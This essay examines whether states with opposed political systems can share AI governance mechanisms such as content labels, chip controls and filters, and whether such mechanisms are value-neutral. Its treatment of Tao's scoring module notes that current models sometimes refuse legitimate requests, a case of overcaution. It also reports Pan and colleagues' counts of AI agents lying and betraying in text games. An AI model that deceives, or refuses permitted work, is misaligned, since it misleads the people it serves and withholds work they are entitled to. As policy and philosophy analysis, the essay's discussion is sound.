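# Can rights-protecting and stability-protecting states share one AI governance architecture, and are its mechanisms value-neutral?

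## The question and the argument for a shared architecture

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and technical controls through which states and companies direct how people build and use AI. One of its simplest controls is a mandatory mark on AI-generated content, which can be a visible notice beside a video or a code in the video's file. China has required such marks since 1 September 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to mark output began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

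A state might require the mark to protect a person from deception. Someone who takes a call in a relative's voice has an interest in knowing that the relative is not speaking. Recital 132 of the AI Act, which appears in Prighter's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, gives a reason of this kind when it refers to "specific risks of impersonation or deception".

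A state might also require the mark to keep rumours from disturbing public order. The Chinese site zgm.cn reported that China's internet regulator complained of false information and damage to the online environment when it announced its rules. The regulator expected labels to alert users and help the authorities trace content. *AI Labeling Regulations*, a commentary published on a Chinese news portal, describes the sort of case that worries officials, such as a false story that an actor had gambled away $1 billion in Macau, and a man whose five agencies produced 4,000 to 7,000 AI-generated rumours a day.

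The same code in the same file would serve either purpose. From cases like this, some people argue that if tests before release, labels, logs, registers, off-switches and checks on chips work the same way whatever the reason for them, then states with opposed political ideas could share these controls and each justify them in its own way. That conclusion depends on whether the controls are politically neutral, and whether neutrality would be enough for states to share them.

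### Two kinds of political system

A *rights-protecting system* is a political order that justifies control of AI mainly by individual rights, which also bind the state. A *stability-protecting system* justifies that control mainly by social order, state security and collective welfare. Both are ideal types, which are pure cases that help classify real states but that no real state matches.

*Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) puts the EU near the rights-protecting type and China near the stability-protecting one. It describes the Chinese approach as "controlled care", in which the state shields consumers from harmful algorithms while keeping ideological control. Asia Society's *Determining the Future of the Internet* similarly contrasts individual autonomy in the United States with collective order in China. The Chinese government would not accept the contrast in that form. Its State Council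 wrote in a white paper, quoted by Asia Society, that "Freedom is the purpose of order, and order is the guarantee of freedom." On that view, a state that secures order first is looking after its citizens' freedom, and critics who treat order and freedom as opposed misunderstand both.

Real states mix the two types. The EU also pursues order. The European Commission's draft guidelines (2026) on the AI Act's transparency duties, for example, exempt systems that the law authorises for law enforcement. Chinese law also grants rights to individuals. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's English text, opens with the aim of protecting citizens' lawful rights and interests alongside the public interest. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the earlier rules on deepfakes and similar content, lists socialist core values,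 national security, the public interest and citizens' rights in one sentence.

In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse observes that Chinese data law resembles its European counterpart on paper and protects citizens against companies, but that it gives way to national security and social stability and leaves the state's own access to data without meaningful independent oversight. The judgement that Chinese policy gives "no attention to the protection of rights", quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *What does safe responsible AI really mean*, is therefore wrong as an account of the legal texts. Risse also criticises the EU, whose Act still permits risky uses in policing and migration control. The two types of state therefore differ mainly in how far rights bind the state, and much less in whether their statutes mention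 rights.

The policy brief *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance* (2024) objects to any sharp division between rights-protecting and stability-protecting states because authoritarian values run through liberal and autocratic societies alike. This is a fair reason not to sort real states neatly into the two types. It does less to weaken the argument for shared controls, which requires only that there are two kinds of justification and that some governments rely on one more than the other.

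### The basic terms

Six terms recur throughout the debate. Most of the examples below come from the Chinese labelling rules; the judge and the filter do not.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A technical or procedural device that makes a control possible | A code in an image file that identifies the provider |
| Policy | The rule that says when, against whom and for what end someone uses a mechanism | Platforms must put a warning beside any file that carries the code |
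| Setting | A part of a mechanism that its operator can change without rebuilding it | The score above which a filter blocks a post |
| Operator | Whoever runs a mechanism and chooses its settings, usually a state agency or a company under its orders | The platform that checks each upload for the code |
| Architecture | A set of mechanisms together with the arrangement of who operates, sees and can change them | Codes, platform checks and six months of logs, plus the rules on who may read the logs |
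| Safeguard | A part of an architecture that restrains the operator | A judge whose permission the police need before they read the logs |

The political effects of a governance mechanism can depend heavily on how it is configured. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device for the chips in AI data centres that states could configure in different ways. They could set it only to verify that the chips' owner was keeping to an agreement, or to automatically enforce rules that many states had negotiated. Verification alone would give no state any new coercive power.

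Who operates a mechanism is part of the architecture, and it can matter even more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the ability to disable chips remotely would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which advocates often compare chip controls, acts with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. A government that imports chips will want to know who can disable them, even if the hardware is identical whoever has that power.

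### The argument in four premises

No author appears to have stated the full argument for a shared architecture. The version here is reconstructed mainly from work on the technical control of AI, comparisons of national regulation, and the philosophy of technology.

*The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (2025), by Yong Tao, a specialist in decision analysis, comes closest of any single text to arguing for a shared architecture. It urges both the United States and China to pass comprehensive AI legislation based on one set of control mechanisms. The first mandate in the set requires AI decisions to stay within the "relevant existing societal ethics, laws, and regulations", which Tao describes as specific to each society and a product of its culture, religion and history. The mandate therefore leaves each country to supply its own rules.

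Tao explains how the slot would work in systems that generate text or images. A module inside the system counts the violations in a draft answer, turns the count into a score and compares the score with a threshold. If the draft fails, the system tries again until a draft passes or time runs out. An American and a Chinese developer could run the same module with different rulebooks and thresholds. Tao also calls AI capabilities "value-neutral", because the same capability can serve good or harmful ends. But this claim is about what AI models can do, and the argument for a shared architecture depends on a similar claim being true of the mechanisms that control them. Tao is also concerned with people losing control of AI, not with how rival political orders can coexist.

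Put together from these materials, the argument runs as follows.

1. A mechanism is separable from the policy it enforces.
2. The normative meaning of a mechanism, that is, its purpose and justification, comes from the political order that uses it.
3. Rights-protecting and stability-protecting states both have reason to want the same mechanisms.
4. Local settings can absorb whatever divides the two kinds of state.

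Therefore one architecture can serve both.

Premises 1 and 2 draw heavily on the *value-neutrality thesis*, the claim that technical artefacts carry no moral or political values and that only their uses do. The argument also has a gap, because the first three premises are about mechanisms, while the conclusion is about an architecture, which also includes operators and safeguards. Only premise 4 can close that gap, and only if disagreements about who runs the controls, and under what restraints, are matters of local setting.

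### What would defeat each premise

To argue against separability (premise 1), a critic needs a mechanism that nobody could build without first deciding whom or what it is for. A content filter is the obvious candidate, since it does nothing until somebody specifies what to block. The defender will answer that the list of banned content is only a setting. The critic must then show that the policy also shapes the filter's design, so that changing the policy means building another filter. Showing that a mechanism and a policy usually occur together is not enough, because separable things often do too. And if only one mechanism proved inseparable, states could leave it out of the shared set, unless the architecture could not work without it.

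The claim that meaning comes from the user (premise 2) has respectable support. According to *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023), Chinese and European statements of AI values look alike, and the two political systems are likely to shape what becomes of them. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied China's draft rules for generative AI, which limited profiling and banned both discrimination and content that contributes to "subversion of state power". O'Shaughnessy concluded in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (2023) that many consensus principles for AI "can just as easily be used to protect authoritarian states". Risse makes the same point about regulation in general: "Everything depends on what it governs for."

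These observations concern principles and laws, however, and wording is easier to adapt to different political aims than a machine is. Premise 2 would be false if some mechanism pushed politics in the same direction whoever ran it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems can lead to authoritarian outcomes inside democratic institutions, and it cites evidence of roughly this sort, including Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras. Such cases would count against the premise only if a comparison ruled out the simpler explanation that democratic officials chose heavier surveillance and bought the equipment for it.

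Shared demand (premise 3) looks like the easiest premise to confirm, but it fails if each side wants a version of a mechanism that the other would refuse. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who has taken part in consultations on her country's AI rules, argues in an article translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs that there is already an international consensus on the value of AI labels, and cites documents from the United Nations, the United States, Singapore and the EU. But she also explains that the visible label tells people which content is generated, while the hidden label records who generated it and who spread it. A state concerned with deception might be satisfied with the visible label, while a state concerned with rumour has a strong reason to want the hidden one as well.

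Comparative research supports the premise that states have common needs in governing AI, but casts doubt on the conclusion that these needs lead to a common design. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms. They differ in nearly everything else, including the legal force of their rules and how they decide which systems the rules cover.

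States may not need a shared architecture to cooperate if different instruments can reach similar outcomes. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, call this functional equivalence and report finding it in 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). To reduce bias in AI, for example, ASEAN calls for fairness safeguards when organisations deploy a system, while the African Union commits itself to data that represent African cultures. But policy documents record what governments intend and provide little evidence that the outcomes match.

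That leaves premise 4, on local settings, which the critic can defeat with one disagreement that no setting can accommodate. The most likely candidates concern power over the operator. O'Shaughnessy holds that AI serves democratic goals only where strong institutions and oversight accompany the technical measures. If so, the two kinds of state differ over a safeguard, and a safeguard does not restrain an operator who is free to turn it off. Remote disablement of chips raises a similar difficulty across borders, because an importing country's local settings cannot change who has the power to disable its chips.

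### Neutral, acceptable, defensible

The claim that one architecture can "serve" both kinds of state may mean that its mechanisms are neutral, that both sides would accept it, or that it is morally defensible. These meanings are easy to confuse in arguments about shared controls, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

Local adjustment does not require value-neutrality. *Cognitive Silicon* (2025), a design for future computing systems, proposes "configurable value layers" that different societies could adjust, but rejects the idea of value-neutral governance in the same passage. It makes the layers adjustable on the grounds that value choices are unavoidable and should be open to challenge. Neutrality also does not guarantee acceptance. An importing state may refuse the chip with the remote lock even if the circuit favours nobody. Governments can also accept a mechanism that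 is not neutral. For example, two governments might both welcome a tracing system because it strengthens whoever governs.

Whether governments accept a shared architecture is an empirical question, settled by what they sign, build and keep, but their acceptance is poor evidence of moral agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels Effect" describes how EU rules spread through companies around the world, and some readers take that spread as a sign that others endorse European values. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that this reading "mistakes market-driven adaptation for moral assent". Similarly, a government may adopt a labelling standard to keep its exporters in business without sharing the philosophy behind it.

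To be defensible, an architecture needs a moral argument, and the people subject to its controls have a claim to be heard in that argument even if they took no part in the negotiations. O'Shaughnessy notes that China's 2023 draft covered private developers but did not address the government's own use of AI. Two governments might easily agree on that scope. For Risse, such an architecture would fail because a commitment to rights must constrain the state as well as the market. A defender of the stability-protecting order would instead ask whether people are safer and more prosperous. Risse, though a critic of the Chinese system, credits its government with lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty and with a genuine commitment to the public good. Both governments could therefore sign the same agreement, and each could defend it at home by a standard that the other rejects.

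## Separating a mechanism from the policy it enforces

Premise 1, that a mechanism can be separated from the policy it enforces, has a precedent in computing. Since about 1970, operating system designers have tried to keep the code that carries out an operation separate from the rules about when to use it.

### The Hydra operating system

An operating system divides a computer's processor time, memory and devices among programs. Its core, the kernel, has privileges that ordinary programs lack. If the rules for dividing these resources are built into the kernel, users can do little to change them.

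The designers of Hydra, an experimental operating system of the 1970s, tried to keep policy out of its kernel. In 1975 Levin and colleagues described a kernel made "(almost) entirely of mechanisms", including mechanisms for scheduling, managing memory and protecting users' data. Ordinary programs outside the kernel supplied the policies. Cohen, describing Hydra's protection system, explained that there are too many protection problems for any system to come with a ready policy for each.

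*HYDRA/C.mmp* (Wulf 1981) describes a kernel that always ran the waiting task with the highest priority, with tasks of equal priority taking turns. Separate programs, called policy modules, decided each task's priority and how long its turn lasted. Several modules could run at once, each in charge of its own tasks, so two groups of users with opposite ideas about good scheduling could share one machine. Those who argue for a shared architecture hope that states can do roughly the same.

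Wulf nevertheless calls the separation a compromise, for two reasons that both matter outside computing. The first is that consulting an outside program at every decision would have taken too long. The kernel therefore kept a general scheduling scheme with some blanks for the modules to fill in, which Wulf calls a "parametrized" policy. A user whose ideas did not fit the blanks presumably had to settle for an approximation.

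The other reason was that the designers assumed any policy module might contain mistakes or even be malicious. They therefore ran the modules under restrictions and kept in the kernel the power to stop one user from starving the rest of resources. The only policy left in the kernel, according to Levin and colleagues, settled conflicting requests, and only as far as fairness required, and no user could switch it off.

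Full separation has remained hard to achieve. Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues later showed that outside programs could steer four policies built into Linux, including the rule for which files to keep in fast memory, with acceptable overhead. But *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) still argues that policies built into kernels cause needless complexity and erratic performance in large data centres. The history of operating systems shows that designers can separate a mechanism from its policy to a considerable degree if they work at it, but it gives no reason to assume that they have done so in any given case.

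### Ford's line between mechanism and policy

The computer scientist Bryan Ford applied the principle to government in a conference address. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, Ford (2020) describes mechanism as a toolbox of technologies that are "generally oblivious to how they are used", and policy as the choice of the right way to use them. He would allow AI in a sensor that measures a car's speed, which is mechanism, but not in the decision that a driver looks suspicious and that the police should stop the car, which is policy. He concedes that "no technology is ever fully neutral" and treats neutrality as a goal for mechanisms.

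Ford counts software that identifies houses and roads in an aerial photograph as mechanism, but he counts software that merely recommends which neighbourhoods need more police attention as policy. He does not think that having a human approve each recommendation changes this, because people tend to accept what the software recommends. His distinction is awkward for the shared architecture, since many of the controls that rival governments might share are detectors that pick out posts or people for official attention, and on his account these are already policy.

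Ford's criticism of training data makes the difficulty worse. He argues that a system that learns from examples silently absorbs the judgements in them. For instance, a rumour detector learns from posts that somebody has marked as rumours. A government with a different idea of what a rumour is would need new examples and a retrained detector, not just a different setting. A defender of premise 1 can correctly reply that the governments would still share the software that trains the detectors, but that is much less than sharing a detector.

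### Why a separable design can still favour someone

The designers of the internet faced a similar problem with many more parties. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) uses "tussle" for the continuing contest among users, companies, copyright holders and governments that want different things from one network. Its main advice is to design for variation in outcome, so that different places can reach different results without breaking the design. It also recommends separating whatever people are likely to fight over from everything else. Internet domain names lack this separation. Because the same names identify machines and express trademarks, trademark disputes have become entangled with the system for finding computers.

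This supports a shared architecture up to a point, but Clark and colleagues also write that "There is no such thing as value-neutral design." One of their examples is the numerical addresses of computers. Traffic is easier to route if a customer's addresses depend on its internet provider, but a customer who changes provider must then renumber its machines, which can be laborious. The addressing scheme contains no rule about competition and every customer is free to leave, yet the scheme helps the provider by making it harder to leave. Other designs help the customer. For example, some providers charge more to anyone who runs a server at home, and a customer can avoid the charge with software that disguises the traffic.

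These examples cast doubt on the inference that a mechanism is neutral because it can be separated from the policy it enforces. A mechanism can be separable from every particular policy and still make some policies much easier to enforce than others.

Governments share a mechanism in wiretapping standards and apply their own laws to it. Clark recalls in *Human rights in the balance*, a talk to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), that the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was invited to develop standards for lawful interception under an American wiretapping law and declined. 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks, took on such work. A subgroup of its security group writes the interception specifications, and the security group's charter commits it to accommodating regional differences in regulation "as far as is practicable".

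A common specification lets each country's law decide who may listen to whom, but that part of the standard would not help a country that wanted a phone network nobody could tap. The IETF's refusal also had a political effect, because governments that wanted interception had to go elsewhere. Clark presents this as a dilemma for designers, who can either build for the outcome they prefer and perhaps lose their influence over what others do, or tolerate a range of outcomes that includes some they dislike.

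### The open slot in Tao's proposal

Tao deliberately accepts a range of outcomes. Of the six mandates he proposes, only the first, on ethics, laws and regulations, takes its content from the society that adopts it. The second requires a way for people to intervene when an AI system could cause serious damage or loss of life. The third requires a user's authorisation before an AI system spends resources such as money or electricity, which also gives people a way to switch it off. The last three give AI a class of identity distinct from that of humans, bar it from owning anything, and bar it from voting or holding office.

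Before the first mandate's scoring module can evaluate a draft, developers must collect the relevant rules and convert them into a form software can use. Tao wants separate scores for ethics, laws and regulations because breaches of each differ in seriousness. A score of zero means full compliance. If a draft fails, the module feeds its scores back into the system to guide the next attempt. Developers set the thresholds, which Tao expects them to find by trial and error in the market. Users may see the scores along with the answer.

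The rulebook might cover fraud, defamation and incitement to violence in one country, and also insults to the head of state in another. Tao sets no condition on what the laws may say, and none of the six mandates limits what a government may have the module block. He expects legislators to sort out outdated or contradictory rules, but a law against insulting the head of state would enter the module on the same terms as a law against fraud.

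The module does not handle every kind of rule equally well, although its openness is what attracts defenders of the shared architecture. It counts violations, so a system that refuses to answer gets a perfect score. Tao observes that current models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, but his score does not count that error. A country that wants to forbid certain speech can put its rule directly into the module, while one that wants to protect lawful speech would also have to count wrongly withheld answers and decide how to weigh them against violations.

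### One detector, two governments

An invented example helps show how far a single setting can do this weighing. A detector checks 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 break some rule. It catches 99% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 99 violators and 9,999 innocent users. Only one flag in 102 is correct, because innocent users so heavily outnumber violators.

An operator must now decide whether to act against a flagged account. Let *p* be the probability that the account breaks the rule, *C_wrong* the cost of acting against an innocent user, and *C_miss* the cost of leaving a violator alone. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_wrong*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *C_miss*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

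(1 − *p*) × *C_wrong* < *p* × *C_miss*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_wrong* / (*C_wrong* + *C_miss*).

A government that considers a wrongful action nine times as bad as a missed violation should act only when *p* is above 0.9. A government with the opposite priorities should act whenever *p* is above 0.1.

Neither should act on a single flag, since *p* is only 99/10,098, or about 0.01. A government would have to consider a missed violation more than 101 times as bad as a wrongful action to justify acting on every flag. Suppose instead that the operator puts the flagged accounts through a second check and then a third, with the same error rates, and that the checks make mistakes independently of one another.

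| Checks failed | Violators still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | *p* for a flagged account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 0.01 |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 0.495 |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 0.99 |

After two checks, the government with a threshold of 0.1 acts against all 198 accounts, about half of them innocent, while the government with a threshold of 0.9 acts against none. After a third check, both would act against the accounts that remain. The two governments can run the same code and differ only in the threshold, so premise 1 holds for this pair of policies.

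Better evidence also narrows the disagreement. Even the government with the low threshold would gain from the third check if it took little time and money, because it would miss one violator and spare 99 innocent users. The two governments differ over what to do when there is no time or money to check again. But real checks are unlikely to be as independent as these. A second detector trained on the same examples would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and *p* after two checks would then be well below 0.495.

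Either kind of state could use either ratio. A rights-protecting government might accept a threshold of 0.1 for searching luggage when it fears a bomb, since a search does little harm to an innocent traveller. A stability-protecting government might require 0.9 before closing accounts if wrongful closures would anger the public.

### What no threshold supplies

Suppose an innocent user loses an account after two checks. The user won't learn what happened or why, whatever the threshold is, unless someone builds a way to notify users, records which rule the operator applied, and employs somebody to read the replies. Ford objects to AI in policy partly because he thinks people must be able to understand and contest the rules that govern them.

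The formula cannot represent a right to a hearing either. Many people believe that the state owes a person a hearing before punishing them, however strong the evidence. Raising *C_wrong* makes punishment rarer, but it never produces a hearing. The formula weighs harm to an innocent person against other considerations, and the operator chooses the weight. An operator who sets it to zero gets a threshold of zero and may act against anyone on the slightest suspicion.

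A record of errors is also missing. The table gives the number of innocent users only because the example stipulates who is guilty. A real operator would see 198 flagged accounts without knowing that 100 were innocent. To find out, someone would have to investigate a sample of accounts, including some the detector had passed, and record the results. Without such a record, *p* is a guess, and a threshold of 0.9 may be letting through far more wrongful actions than the government intends. Both governments therefore have a practical reason to keep one, but the operator has a reason to avoid it because it would be evidence of the operator's mistakes.

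It also matters who may edit the rule, because an official who can change 0.9 to 0.1 can instantly turn the first government's system into the second's. Preventing this takes restrictions on access, a log of changes, and someone outside the operator's chain of command who reads the log. Hydra's kernel imposed restraints of this general kind by limiting what policy modules could do. But Hydra's designers could set those limits because they controlled the kernel on which everyone's programs ran. Nobody has that control over sovereign states, so the states themselves would have to decide whether such restraints should be fixed or optional.

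### A graded test of neutrality

It is more useful to ask how neutral a mechanism is between two particular policies than whether it is neutral in general. A workable test is whether operators can use the mechanism to carry out both policies, whether the two require similar resources, and whether their side effects are similar.

The invented detector works with a threshold of either 0.9 or 0.1. The stricter standard of proof requires one more round of checks, but the detector reads all 1,000,000 accounts in both cases. A government whose policy is to monitor nobody without prior suspicion could not use it, because it finds the 100 violators by reading everyone's account. If the policy is to punish nobody without a hearing, operators can still use the detector, but only after somebody has paid for the hearings.

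The other cases fall short of neutrality in different ways. Provider-based internet addresses let customers stay or leave, but make leaving much harder. The interception standard can work whether or not a country requires a judge's warrant, but either way it leaves the network ready for tapping. Tao's module is close to neutral between two lists of banned content if the lists are equally clear, but much less neutral between banning speech and protecting it.

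The result depends heavily on which two policies one compares. A defender of shared controls will pick two policies that set different thresholds, and a critic will pick one that rejects the whole mechanism. A fair comparison uses policies that governments want. On that basis, premise 1 is strongest where governments disagree about numbers or lists, and weakest where one side objects to the monitoring itself or insists on restraining the operator.

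Once a government has built the detector for cautious use, at a threshold of 0.9, a successor could switch to aggressive use, at 0.1, for almost no extra money. The two policies may also cost about the same to run.

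## Whether technical artefacts can carry moral or political values

Premise 2 of the argument for a shared architecture is that a mechanism takes its purpose and justification from the political order that uses it. A government that believes this can adopt a label or off-switch from another country without worrying that it is also adopting that country's politics. The value-neutrality thesis, that only the uses of technical artefacts carry moral or political values, would justify this confidence.

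Boaz Miller illustrates the thesis that technology is value-neutral with a knife in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* One person uses it to murder somebody, and another uses it to peel an orange for someone who is starving. A defender of the thesis would judge the two acts but not the knife. Most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis, but Heyndels (2023) observes in *Technology and Neutrality* that many other people take it for granted, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull.

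Heyndels interprets the neutrality thesis as a claim about what is possible, namely that no technical artefact could embody a moral value. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute it. But the refutation would not establish how common value-laden artefacts are, and a particular log or filter might still be neutral. Defenders of a shared architecture could therefore give up the general thesis, but they would then have to argue that each mechanism is neutral.

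### The argument that nobody can find the values

The best-known defence comes from Joseph Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Miller reconstructs it as follows.

1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
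3. Therefore artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as the endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. By this definition, someone who claims to value the end of poverty but does nothing about it does not really value it. A bridge endorses nothing and has no motives, so the definition more or less rules out from the start that artefacts can have values. Pitt admits that this may be hasty and offers further arguments.

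Pitt discusses a road bridge that an official supposedly had built too low for buses, to keep poor city residents away from the beach. The blueprint gives both the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one a human value and the other a mere measurement. An observer of the finished bridge finds only bricks, stones and pavement. Pitt asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

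Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would embody. The football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech, means prestige to the president, a possible career to the players, and everything good about the place to its admirers. These values are people's, and he sees no reason to attribute any of them to the stadium.

The word "trivial" in the conclusion covers a different possibility. Everyone who designs, builds or sells a product makes decisions, and Pitt thinks every human decision involves values. In that sense an F-16 fighter jet is full of values, but so is everything else people make, and singling out one value as the jet's own would be arbitrary. People decide whether to use the same jet to delight a crowd by flying over a football match or to kill.

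### Why function and intention matter

Miller objects that the first premise confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Some cities put high dividers on benches to stop homeless people from sleeping on them. Most passers-by never notice the purpose, and Miller thinks values are often effective because they are hidden, since an open ban would meet more opposition.

But a value can be hard to notice and still be identifiable. Heyndels points out that a person who cannot program would learn nothing from a social network's code about whether it boosts its owner's posts, while a programmer could find out. Heyndels is right that, to refute the premise, Miller would need an artefact with a value that nobody could identify, and Miller does not offer one. A value that nobody could ever detect also could not help a government decide whether to import a mechanism.

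Miller has further arguments against the second premise. Designers sometimes state their values in design documents, as the makers of a game for teaching girls to program did with autonomy and gender equity. For cases without such documents, he proposes a Values-Principle: an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are needed to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The bench dividers would qualify if their only purpose was to keep people from lying down. If they also helped elderly people to stand up, the principle would not settle whether they embody a value, because it states only a sufficient condition. A designer can therefore keep the principle from applying by offering one other reasonable justification for the feature.

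Heyndels doubts that Miller's examples would persuade a defender of neutrality. Miller argues, for example, that a danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights. The defender can agree that only some materials are suitable for such a sign and still maintain that the materials do not themselves embody safety.

Heyndels thinks the mistake is to treat an artefact as a merely physical object. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but judging it a bad hammer requires knowing what a hammer is for, which involves function and intention. Researchers routinely identify functions. Historians work out from documents why somebody built a thing, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's contribution to group identity. If records show that an official wanted a low bridge to exclude people, and that is mostly what the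 bridge does, Heyndels would say that the evidence has revealed a value.

Heyndels holds that an artefact can go against a value even if nobody intended it to. Miller mentions an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. For Heyndels, such a device goes against fairness because it contributes to an existing inequality.

Pitt would answer that the records are evidence only about the official. He accepts that an official's prejudices might explain why a structure is there, but denies that the structure has those prejudices. The central disagreement is whether a bridge's purpose is part of what the bridge is. Heyndels has the stronger position, because it is hard to explain what a bridge is without mentioning what it is for.

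If an artefact's values depend on what people intend and do with it, however, critics of neutrality must concede that those values can change when the users change. Heyndels accepts this. He thinks an artefact plausibly embodies a different value where most of its later uses deserve a different moral verdict from its original purpose. Two governments that ran copies of one mechanism for opposed ends might then have artefacts with opposed values. That is close to premise 2, and a defender of the shared architecture can accept it.

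Miller's reply to the charge of triviality is harder for the defender to answer. He argues that values in artefacts matter because they can outlast the people and attitudes that put them there. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water, electricity and communications lines. Old software can be almost as hard to change. In 2016 the American nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks, and organisations hesitate to replace such systems when nobody remembers how they work. A parliament could repeal a labelling law quickly, but every camera and editing program in the country might still write the label.

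The dispute also affects what engineers may build. Miller draws on Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers for speed and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. If such a furnace is neutral, engineers must weigh its possible good uses against the bad ones, but if it is evil in itself, they should not build it even in an emergency. Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality so they can blame machines for their own actions. Miller replies that people can also use a belief in neutrality to excuse themselves. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians who thought their work was morally neutral.

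### Dikes, guns and what an artefact makes likely

Philosophers who believe in embedded values disagree chiefly about how the values get there. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes answer that designers put them there. In their view, an artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and the design can contribute to it. Miller quotes their comparison of a sea dike with a knife. A knife is for cutting, which may or may not contribute to somebody's health, whereas a sea dike is for protection from floods, which can hardly be separated from safety, the value that people build dikes to secure.

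Michael Klenk raises two objections. Since nobody can change what a designer intended, the account fixes an artefact's values when it is designed, even if people later adapt it to different ends. The account also makes those values hard to discover, because physically identical objects would have different values if a manufacturer copied a prototype exactly but for its own reasons. This could easily happen with AI controls, since one country may design a logging tool to catch faults and another may copy the code to watch its users.

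Klenk's account relies instead on affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. Affordances depend on both the object and its surroundings. A chair, for example, affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. A log that names users makes officials more likely to look people up, whatever its designer intended. How much more likely depends on the local law and the officials. On Klenk's view, one mechanism may therefore embody somewhat different values in two countries, but neither government can choose those values freely, because the physical object limits what people can do with it.

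The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* explains that Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek go further and treat technology as a mediator between people and the world. Verbeek argues that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman and the adversary into a potential victim. Miller, who broadly sympathises with this approach, carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Such reports are poor evidence about guns in general, and officials' impressions of how a surveillance system affects them would raise the same doubt.

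### When the artefact makes choices

Most of these examples are objects that don't make choices. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue that AI systems are a harder case for Pitt, using his own definition of a value. If a value is a preferred state of affairs that motivates action, an AI agent has something very like one, because it ranks possible outcomes and acts to bring about the highest-ranked ones. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that the agent is conscious.

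Swoboda and Lauwaert also do not count every machine that behaves well as carrying moral values. A cash machine reports balances honestly but contains no representation of honesty. They look for an internal model that ranks actions by moral desirability and reliably guides the system's choices. Their evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Pan and colleagues let AI agents play 134 text-based adventure games and counted the agents' lies, killings, thefts and other transgressions.

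One kind of agent learned by trial and error to collect as many of the games' achievements as it could. Pan and colleagues gave a version of it an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements. This model scored each possible action for immorality, and a high score made the agent less likely to choose that action. The agent with the conscience did better in ten categories of transgression and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. When the researchers simply instructed an agent based on the language model GPT-4 to be good, it did marginally worse on deception and better on everything else.

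The two methods support different conclusions about neutrality. An operator can replace an instruction in seconds with a different moral code, so the value belongs to the model and the instruction together. The conscience's judgements come from training, so an operator who disagreed with them would have to retrain it. The conscience resembles the scoring module in Tao's proposal, except that Tao leaves the rulebook to each society. Pitt could still reply that the preferences belong to the programmers, but this is less convincing here than with a bridge, because the ranking is in the software and researchers can test it by offering the agent new choices.

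Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, likewise think that developers can build a richer set of values into AI than into simpler artefacts. It makes sense to ask whether an AI system would show compassion across many situations, but not whether a hammer would. An AI system that helps to govern other AI systems is therefore less likely to be value-neutral than a file format.

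### Winner's two claims about politics

The example of low bridges in Pitt's argument comes from Langdon Winner, who made two claims about artefacts and politics in 1980. The milder claim is that a design can settle a dispute in a community. Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York, supposedly had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses to pass under. This would have kept Black residents who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches, without any council having to vote to exclude them. Gabriel and Ghazavi add the example of Baron Haussmann's redesign of Paris, where open boulevards made it easier to move troops and harder to protest.

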